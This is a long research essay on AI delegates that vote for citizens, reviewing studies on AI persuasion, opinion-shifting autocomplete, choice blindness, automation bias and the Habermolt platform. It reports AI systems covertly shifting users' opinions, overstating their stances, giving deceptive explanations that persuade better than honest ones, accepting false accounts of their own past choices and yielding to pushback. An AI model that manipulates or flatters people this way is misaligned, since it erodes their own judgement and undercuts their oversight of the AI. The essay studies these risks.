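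Most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence, and about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. One possible reason is that people warned about false claims know what to reject, while a one-sided suggestion can be true.

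In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence arises. They replayed the writing sessions of 19 people and interviewed them about each step, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had finished working out what they wanted to say. People then judged whether they agreed with the suggested idea and developed it, instead of searching their memory for ideas. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after accounting for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

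This account applies to delegates more easily than self-perception or dissonance does, because citizens need not believe they wrote anything. Ana reads a position on AI tutors at the same time as she first reads about them. She judges whether "parents cannot help with problems they do not know about" is a sensible reason, and she accepts it because it is. She may never think of the objection that a child who expects the tutor to tell their parents will stop confiding in it. Her right to edit the opinion makes her feel in control but does not bring this objection to mind.

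### Statements stronger than the person's own view

Even when a delegate votes correctly, its statement can be stronger or weaker than the citizen's view. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement, listing their reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers judged both paragraphs without knowing which came from a model.

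When AI helped them write, people seemed more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). Most said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

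Telling writers about the distortions did not change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the distortions. Röttger and colleagues reduced the unwanted distortions with reward models, which score candidate texts so that the system can choose among them, but writers were then less willing to accept the resulting text.

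The distortion was largest when the model had little to work from. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a scale, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. On a new question, a delegate may not even have a rating. Apparent confidence rose most for writers who had sounded unsure. It rose 18.3 points for those near the bottom of the range and 2.6 for those near the top.

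A yes-or-no fidelity check would miss this kind of error. If Ana leans slightly towards the rule and her delegate writes a firm defence of it, their votes match but the statement is stronger than her view. Röttger and colleagues found that people readily endorse a stronger version of their opinion as their own, even when it is next to what they have just written. A citizen reading a delegate's statement usually has no text of their own to compare it with. The study measured how the writers came across to others, so it does not show that the writers themselves became more extreme.

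### Can a delegate report what its citizen first thought?

If the organisers suspect that Ana's yes came from her delegate, they might ask the delegate whether she had supported the rule before it voted. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to be careful with the answer.

Wu studied the kind of human feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. In four trials per person, Wu then presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked for reasons. People detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. This is a far lower detection rate than in most of the political experiments, probably because people had little stake in which response was better. Some missed swaps did not change what people thought, since the reasons they gave fitted their original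 choice.

Wu then gave fifteen language models a similar task. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of trials. The models' earlier answers were still in the conversation, so they could have detected the false claim by checking them.

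When the first answer contained only the choice and no reasons, four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest increase, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models detected almost every false account with or without the reasons. Explicit pressure was a bigger problem. When the message described the choice correctly but pushed the model to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

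The experiment concerned the models' own choices, not a user's earlier views, and most of the models were small or are now old. But a delegate that has to report Ana's first view faces a similar task with a worse record, because her profile does not show which views came from the delegate. It may also give in if she insists that she has always held her current view. A delegate's report is therefore weak evidence of what a citizen first believed, unless the original answer is still on record.

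### How these settings differ from a standing delegate

Some differences suggest that a delegate would have less influence than these experiments found. Ana knows that the delegate cast the vote, so she can reject it by blaming the software. The people in Lund thought they were looking at their own answers, so rejecting one meant admitting a mistake. Even the participants who gave no reasons had to state the altered position aloud to an experimenter, whereas Ana only reads an email. The writing assistants were designed to favor one side, and they intervened while people were still forming their sentences. A delegate that tries to represent its citizen will often take a position she already holds, in which case there is no view to change.

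Other differences could make a delegate more influential. In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers altered answers to questions that people had just considered, so participants had an original view to remember. Ana has no original view on AI tutors, and people in Lund accepted alterations more readily when they were less confident in their answers. A delegate is also presented as knowing the citizen, and Glickman and Sharot's study of faces and dots showed that a source's label can change how far people follow it. The experiments lasted minutes or a week and ended with an explanation of what had happened. A delegate may repeat a position for months without anyone telling the citizen that it began as a guess.

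Silently reading a delegate's vote once will therefore probably persuade fewer people to adopt its position than the altered answers in Lund did, at least among those with a settled view. This is much less certain for citizens who first see a question alongside their delegate's answer. Those who then defend the vote to a colleague or relative voice the position themselves, which they did not do when they only read it. Most delegates also supply arguments for the vote, and arguments can persuade people regardless of who makes them.

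## How far do a representative's positions and arguments move the people represented?

Ana's email contains a vote and a reason for it, and either could change her mind. Politicians also announce positions and argue for them, and some have let researchers vary the messages their constituents receive.

### Letters and meetings with human representatives

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, ran two experiments with eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state. They first surveyed voters by phone about four of each legislator's positions, choosing ones that were likely to be unpopular in the district. The legislator then wrote to some of these voters on official paper, stating a position the voter had not agreed with in the survey. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers asked for the voters' views again in a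 seemingly unrelated survey. Since none of the voters had already agreed with the position they received, the results come close to measuring the conversion rate (c), though some of these voters had no opinion rather than an opposing one.

In the first experiment, 395 voters answered both surveys. Those who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator than those who had not.

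The second experiment tested whether the reasons mattered, with seven other legislators and 17 issues. A control group got a letter that took no position. Another group got a letter that stated the legislator's position with almost no justification, for example that a state-run pension plan would benefit many residents and their families. The rest got a letter that stated the same position but argued for it more fully. The pension letter, for example, described the success of the existing plan for state employees and how few Americans have retirement savings.

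The short letter raised agreement by 4.5 points and the long one by 3.2, and either increase could be due to chance. On a scale that counted undecided voters as halfway to agreement, only the short letter had a statistically significant effect. The estimates give no sign that the arguments helped, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Many voters may never have read the arguments. In the first experiment, just over half of those who were sent a letter remembered getting something from the legislator that year, compared with 20% of those who weren't sent one. The results therefore measure the effect of sending a letter, and the effect of reading one is probably larger.

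Voters also thought no less of a legislator who had taken a position they opposed. If citizens treat delegates the same way, they may trust a delegate just as much after a wrong vote and would have little reason to stop it from voting on further questions. However, people expect legislators to use their own judgement, while a delegate is supposed to vote as its citizen would, so a citizen who recognises a wrong vote has more reason to hold it against the delegate.

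Gabriel Lenz reached a similar conclusion without an experiment. As Broockman and Butler recount, his work, including the 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, found that voters often adopt the policy views of politicians they already favour. Such research relies on panel surveys, which are repeated interviews with the same people and cannot show why their views changed. For example, after the televised debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford in 1976, viewers tended to adopt their preferred candidate's position on unemployment insurance. They may have found his argument convincing, or they may have trusted him and learned where he stood, and their survey answers would be the same in both cases.

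Live discussion had larger effects than letters. Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues arranged 20 online meetings between members of the US Congress and their constituents (*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, 2015). Twelve House members discussed immigration in groups of about 20, and Senator Carl Levin discussed the treatment of terrorism suspects with 175 people. The control group got the same background reading but no meeting.

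A week later, people who attended the House meetings had moved 14.4% of the full scale towards their representative on a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, relative to the control group. Those who met Levin had moved 9.2% of the scale towards him on waterboarding, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Participants did not move significantly towards their representatives on related issues that hardly came up, such as the number of legal immigrants or the closure of Guantánamo Bay.

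Trust in the representative rose by more than 10% of the scale in both experiments, but this alone did not move people towards the representative's other positions. People had heard neither a position nor a reason on the neglected issues, so the meetings cannot show which matters. The letters are better evidence, and they suggest that a position with hardly any reasons can move a few percent of people. A delegate that reported only its votes could therefore still influence its citizen.

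### AI systems that argue for a position

AI persuasion experiments test much stronger arguments than the letters contained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They then compared the people whose chatbot backed one candidate with those whose chatbot backed the other. Because the chatbots argued in opposite directions, the difference between the groups overstates the effect of a single chatbot.

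In the 2024 US election, the difference was 3.1 points in the share who would vote for Kamala Harris and 2.2 points in the share who would vote for Donald Trump. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the differences ranged from 6.3 to 9.8 points. The changes from before to after the conversation were smaller. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points, and the Canadian chatbots raised their candidates' shares by 5.0 and 7.2 points.

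Facts made the chatbots more persuasive in some cases. When the Canadian chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence, the gain for the Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, dropped from 7.2 to 2.5 points. The same instruction made no clear difference for his opponent, Mark Carney. In Poland, neither removing facts nor removing personalisation had a clear effect on vote choice.

A fourth experiment came closer to a delegate's work because it concerned a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic substances. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, the conversations shifted views there too, and about a third of the effect in the study remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. According to a commentary it quotes,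 such systems can spread uneven inaccuracies even when told to be truthful.

Most questions for a delegate would be about policies, not candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Conversations moved them an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who disagreed at the start, the average shift was 15.2 points.

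Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI, which resembles a delegate's explanation more closely than a conversation does. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points (2.94/0.41). The figures for GPT-4.5 imply nearly the same effect. In the United States, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that AI-written messages without a conversation changed attitudes on policies as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

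Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and similar facts. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

Information mattered more. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more factual claims generally persuaded people more, but the claims were often less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The false claims did not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. David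 Rand, a co-author of this study and the election study, also says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In a later project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were either recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, or people with strong incentives to win. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

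In the first two studies, AI moved people 13.9 points more than the neutral chat. It was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. In a third study, it was 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. Of the people who opposed the AI's position at the start, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

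The advantage seems to come from how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters, though it still moved people nearly 10 points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

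Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A fidelity check could therefore give quite different impressions of the same delegate depending on whether it was held on the evening of a conversation or the next year.

### When the explanation is wrong

A delegate can get both its vote and its explanation wrong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations on 1,192 participants, collecting 23,840 observations. An AI that misclassified information influenced people's beliefs more when it explained its answer than when it gave the answer alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

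The explanations made a difference here, although the fuller justifications in the legislators' letters did not, possibly because participants in an online experiment are more likely to read an explanation than people opening their post. The participants were also judging whether information was true, and a good explanation is evidence on that question. Ana is deciding whether she supports a rule, which an accurate reason may not settle.

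Ana's delegate could have a similar effect without deceiving her. Suppose its email said that she would support the rule because she wants teachers to keep her informed. She does want that, and the step from teachers to AI tutors sounds natural, so she may not notice that the delegate guessed it. A fact-checker could not correct this kind of mistake, because only Ana can judge a claim about what she values, and she has not yet thought about the question.

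### Tools that recommend a party

Voting advice applications give advice based on a person's own views, as a delegate does. Users state their positions on a list of policies, and the software shows which parties or candidates match them best. Millions of people have used these tools, which have no instruction to persuade them, so research on them helps show how far people follow advice presented as reflecting their own opinions.

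*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, by Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It found an odds ratio of 1.44 for vote choice, with large differences between studies. If 20% of people would make a certain choice without the tool, this ratio means that about 26% would make it with the tool.

The average combines studies whose results differ by method. *Quality not quantity* reports that the meta-analysis found far smaller effects in field experiments, "if they exist at all", than in observational research. Some randomised trials have found sizeable effects on vote choice and others none. People who choose to use such a tool may already be more interested in the election or less sure of their vote, so they might have changed their minds without it. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) avoids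 part of this problem by comparing cantons that smartvote, a Swiss application, reached at different times. The arrival of smartvote led more voters to split their ballots between parties, but no particular party seemed to benefit.

Data from a delegate platform would have the same weakness. Citizens who read every explanation may agree with their delegate more often than those who ignore the emails, but they may also have spent longer on the interview or liked the delegate's positions from the start. Comparing the two groups would not show what effect the explanations had.

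### A rough range for the conversion rate

None of these experiments used a delegate, but they can narrow the range of plausible values for c. Each compares people exposed to a position with people who were not, so the estimates below include only the changes that exposure caused.

The letters raised agreement by 3.2 to 6.5 points among people who had not agreed before, so c is about 0.03 to 0.07 for each letter sent. The first legislator's letter raised the share of people who remembered hearing from him by about 30 points. If it influenced only people who remembered it, c for them would be about 0.2 (0.065/0.30). This is probably too high, since some people will have read the letter and forgotten it.

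The AI experiments report shifts on a 100-point scale, and most of these shifts are averages over everyone. Turning them into a conversion rate takes two steps:

1. Estimate the shift among opponents. In the 2025 experiments, it was 1.62 times the average shift (15.2/9.4). A written message that moves everyone by 7 points on average would then move opponents by about 11.3.
2. Estimate how many opponents cross the midpoint. If their starting positions are spread evenly from 0 to 50 and all of them move by 11.3 points, the share who cross is 11.3/50, or about 0.23.

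The same method gives 0.30 for the average conversation in 2025 and 0.45 for the stronger AI persuaders in 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the opponents who ended up in support in the 2026 experiments, which provides a check on the second estimate. The observed share was 48%, close to the estimate. It should be slightly higher than the estimate because it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway.

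| Exposure | Time of check | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator's letter, everyone who was sent one | About a week | 0.03–0.07 |
| Legislator's letter, if only those who remembered it were influenced | About a week | 0.2 |
| 200-word AI message | Immediately | 0.23 |
| Average AI conversation, 2025 | Immediately | 0.30 |
| Conversation at the 2025 average, with the fading seen for GPT-4o | One month | 0.11–0.13 |
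| AI conversation, 2026 | Immediately | 0.45 |
| AI conversation, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 0.07 |

For a citizen who reads how the representative voted and a short reason, a c of roughly 0.05 to 0.25 within the first week seems plausible. The value of 0.30 used earlier to illustrate the loop is therefore high for a single email, though not for a conversation. If people's views are settled, c could fall below this range, as it did with the American presidential candidates, where one conversation changed only about two votes in a hundred.

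If exposure makes nobody reverse, the earlier delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.62 would score 0.64 at a c of 0.05 and 0.715 at a c of 0.25. It would need a c of about 0.21 to reach the 0.70 threshold for voting without consultation, so exposure would change the organisers' decision at the high end of the range but hardly affect it at the low end.

Comparing citizens' answers before and after exposure would give a higher c than these estimates, because the comparison would also include the ordinary inconsistency seen in the Lund experiments.

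### How a delegate differs from these persuaders

The most important difference between a delegate and the models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments is that all of those models were instructed to persuade, and a delegate is not. The strongest models also made dozens of claims in a conversation that people were paid to have, while a delegate's email may contain one claim, and its citizen may not open it. Both differences suggest that c is lower for a delegate. But an explanation of a vote, like the one Ana read, is one-sided even when nobody means it to persuade, because it gives only the reasons for that vote.

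The delegate's information about its citizen probably raises c only slightly, judging by the small gains from personalisation in the British experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The customisation result agrees with the British experiments, but the interaction result conflicts with them, and they were much larger. These studies tested whether a message is more persuasive when the model has information about the reader, but not whether it is more persuasive when readers believe the model knows them, which could matter more for a delegate.

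Trust should also raise c. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased, and a delegate that works for the citizen should seem less biased than most sources. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Similarly, in WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Daniel Butler expects better-known officials to have larger effects than the state legislators did.

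Voters may follow a legislator because they assume legislators understand the policy better than they do. A citizen has no such reason to follow a delegate that only reports her own views. She would have that reason if she also saw the delegate as a well-informed adviser, and people who already ask chatbots how to vote may well see it that way.

Frequent contact pushes c up over time, since a new message can arrive before the effect of the last one has faded. Suppose that each monthly message on a question adds the same shift and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next message. The total just after a message would then settle at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the shift from a single message. The shift builds up much less than in the earlier calculation, where nothing faded between exposures. Whether repeated conversations add up this way is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues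 name it as a question for future research.

People can be easier to persuade on obscure topics because they have weaker views and seldom hear the other side, whereas in an election the rival campaign responds. The 2026 experiments weakly support this, since AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). But people also pay less attention to obscure topics, so they are less likely to read an explanation and be persuaded by it.

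Together, these differences suggest a c in the lower half of the range for a citizen who skims a weekly email. But a citizen who asks the delegate to explain its vote gives it her attention, and it can answer each of her doubts. If she does this shortly before a fidelity check, the conversation figures are the better guide, even if she asked only to find out whether the delegate had represented her correctly.

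## Do people notice and correct a delegate that gets them wrong?

If a short email changes the minds of at most a quarter of the citizens who disagree with their delegate, at least three-quarters of them still have a wrong vote to correct. A delegate system depends on these citizens to object, because only the citizen can recognise the mistake. She has to open the email, notice that she would have voted differently, and think that objecting is worth her time.

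### Missing errors and following them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning. It leads people to make errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its incorrect advice (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

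In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who had only the instruments. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, many students followed it even though the instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it.

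Citizens could make errors of omission or commission. A Habermolt user who checks only the action at the top of the weekly email, and so misses a worse mistake in another deliberation, would make an error of omission. Accepting a wrong vote despite having reasons against it is an error of commission.

Experts are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they are still misled by them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. People could come to trust a delegate in the same way if it first handles easy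 questions, where most people agree and its profile of the citizen hardly matters.

Recent experiments with language models show a similar pattern. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people an AI system to use on reasoning problems and secretly varied whether its answers were right. People accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less, accepted the faulty reasoning more often.

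*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to the same cases with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. But when the model gave wrong advice to physicians who had been right without it, they kept their correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

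Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Citizens probably fall between these two groups. Ana cares more about a rule for her daughter's school than an online worker cares about a stranger's case, but she has no professional knowledge to check the vote against. Her one answer to a consultation is also unlikely to decide anything.

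### Why a political vote is hard to check

The physicians, radiologists and students could all have checked the advice against something outside themselves, such as a scan or an instrument. Ana can check the delegate only against her own view, which she may be forming while she reads its reasons.

The usual remedy is to have the system explain its output. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than solving the task alone, and could otherwise increase it. A route through a maze is easy to check because following it takes less work than finding it. But to check what her delegate says about her view of the rule on AI tutors, Ana has to decide whether she supports the rule, so an explanation saves her no work unless she skips that decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education,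 likewise reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

Ana can easily check part of an explanation, such as the claim that she wants to hear from teachers, and confirming that part may lead her to accept the vote as well. The physicians may have done something similar with citations. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. The cases with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so citations may not explain the whole gap. Instead of a citation, a delegate's email could quote the citizen's own interview, which would probably look even more convincing.

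Including reasons also seems to make AI recommendations more influential on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with reasons influenced people's moral decisions about as much as pressure from other people did, while recommendations without reasons had less influence.

People may also fail to notice that they have no view. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of these details wrong, so following it was rarely sensible. Three stronger models also got the hardest question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

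In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as a delegate's vote does, and the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with access to the mostly wrong advice.

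Unlike the questions about film details, Ana's question has no correct answer, but "I don't know" would still have been an accurate reply from her. If exposure makes that reply as rare for political questions as it is for film details, a fidelity check held afterwards will record many firm answers from people who had no view beforehand. The delegate could also say that it has no clear position. Habermolt tells its delegates to do this when the profile gives no clear signal, although the many near-identical opinions on the site suggest that they don't always do it.

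### What silence means on Habermolt

Habermolt provides the only figures from a working platform on how often people correct their delegates. Low and colleagues report that 91 users had submitted at least one opinion through a delegate hosted by the site, and only 8 of them had ever revised one. Of all opinions, 82% were never revised. The other 18% may include updates that delegates made during their scheduled runs, as well as corrections by users.

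If silence meant agreement, the delegates would have to be extraordinarily accurate. The site has 2,404 opinions from 159 delegates, or about 15 each. Suppose every user had 15 opinions, mistakes occurred independently and users corrected every mistake they found. For only 8 of 91 users to have anything to correct, each opinion would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. Even at 95% accuracy, more than half of the users would have found at least one mistake. Some delegates will have been much more active than others, and mistakes probably cluster among users with poor profiles, so the accuracy required is lower than 99.4%, but it would still be far above what any test of a delegate has shown.

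Most of the silence must therefore have other causes. Some users never open the email. Others notice a mistake but do not think it worth fixing, and some have come to hold the delegate's view, so they see no mistake. To illustrate how these cases mix, suppose a delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.62 casts 100 votes and users read half of them. A quarter of those who read a wrong vote come to agree with it, and half of the rest correct it. The blind fidelity is the average match in the Stanford class, and the other rates are illustrative.

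| What happens to the vote | Number of votes |
|---|---|
| Right, and the citizen leaves it alone | 62 |
| Wrong, but the citizen never reads it | 19 |
| Wrong, but the citizen adopts it | 5 |
| Wrong, and the citizen notices but does nothing | 7 |
| Wrong, and the citizen corrects it | 7 |

Citizens leave 93 votes alone, and 62 of them (67%) are right. Knowing that a citizen left a vote alone raises the chance that it was right by only five points. The organisers could learn more by asking the silent citizens whether they agree with the vote. This would reveal those who had noticed a mistake and done nothing, but the five who adopted the delegate's position would give the same answer as the 62 whose delegate was right. The question would also bring the vote to the attention of the 19 who had not read it, and some of them might adopt its position too.

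Attempts to correct a delegate can also fail. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which users told their delegate what was wrong with an opinion. Users saved a new version in nine cases and gave up in three. In one of the three, a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The delegate conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for world government, and the user left. The site would then show the unrevised opinion, as it would if the user had agreed with it.

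Several users wanted a weaker claim. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and others asked the delegate to acknowledge a second option. The instructions for writing opinions help explain this, because they forbid hedging and presenting both sides. These users noticed that the delegate had overstated their views, but about half of the complaints came after an email asking users to review particularly risky opinions. Low and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what prompting can achieve.

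A correction is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the delegate made a mistake or that the user changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind", so that the site could treat the two cases differently. If the delegate was wrong, its earlier opinions on similar questions are probably wrong too, but if the user changed their mind, those opinions were still accurate when the delegate wrote them.

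The proposal would better record the few edits people make, but it relies on people knowing what they used to think. Participants in the Lund experiments often did not know this, even minutes after answering. Low and colleagues also say that no existing platform, including theirs, can detect whether taking part through a delegate changes people's preferences.

### Do people know whether an AI shares their preferences?

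Citizens are more likely to check a delegate if they suspect it differs from them, but two experiments suggest that people are poor at judging such differences. Both experiments concern economic choices, where the best answer depends on what the person wants, as it does in political choices.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which had no information about them.

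When dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. Individuals also expected the AI's choices to resemble their own. For each extra token someone gave away, they predicted that the AI would give about a third of a token more. The corresponding figure ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the problems. People who had used AI more were no better at predicting its choices.

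He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this could lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the AI makes the best choice for an average person, and let θ be the distance between a particular person's ideal choice and that average. Delegating then costs this person θ². If they project a share ρ of their own preferences onto the AI, they expect it to come part of the way towards them, and so expect a smaller loss:

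expected loss = (1 − ρ)²θ²

With ρ = 0.4, which is typical of the experiment, people expect only 36% of the true loss from delegating. Someone with θ = 2 would lose 4 units but expect to lose 1.44. If deciding for themselves would take 2 units of effort, they would delegate even though they would be better off not doing so.

A delegate has a profile, so its citizen has some reason to expect a match. He and colleagues allow for this by treating θ as the part of a person's preferences that personalisation misses. For Ana, that part includes her view on AI tutors. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think people will go on projecting their own preferences for longer, because people who want different things cannot all be right about the same answer. People projected their preferences onto other people to a similar extent, so the mistake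 is not specific to AI.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 participants each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions describing their preferences. One AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's choices, and another received the written instructions. Participants then decided which agent should choose for them in new lotteries.

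The agents matched the participants' own later choices 74% of the time when they worked from past choices and 71% when they worked from instructions. An agent with no information about the person scored 65%, so even past choices added only nine points. Among participants for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% had picked the better one, which is not clearly different from chance. Of all participants, 82% picked the agent they believed was at least as good, so they were not choosing carelessly. They also greatly overestimated the difference between the agents.

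This experiment was a hard test of judgement. Participants chose an agent before seeing any of the agents' decisions, and the agents often differed by only one or two questions out of 13, so chance could determine which one scored higher. Picking the worse agent therefore made little difference for most people. The result is more worrying when a citizen decides, before reading anything, how much to let the delegate do and how closely to watch it. If she overestimates how well it matches her, she has less reason to open the email at all.

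### Asking an AI for moral verdicts

Some people want an AI to tell them what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so researchers did not have to read them. One category covered users who hand over moral judgements to the AI, whose values could then replace their own. A conversation counted as severe if the user did this systematically, and as moderate if the AI regularly decided what was right or wrong.

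Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Moderate and severe cases together numbered 7,883, or about one in 190 conversations. In nearly all of these, users asked for verdicts with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back against the answer. Most of the verdicts concerned partners, relatives and the user's own behaviour, not public policy. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions got more positive ratings than average.

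Sharma and colleagues measured the opportunity for influence and found no case in which they could show that a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak evidence that distortion did not happen, because their method could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A user who had adopted the AI's judgement would see no problem to report. For the same reason, users' silence on Habermolt is hard to interpret.

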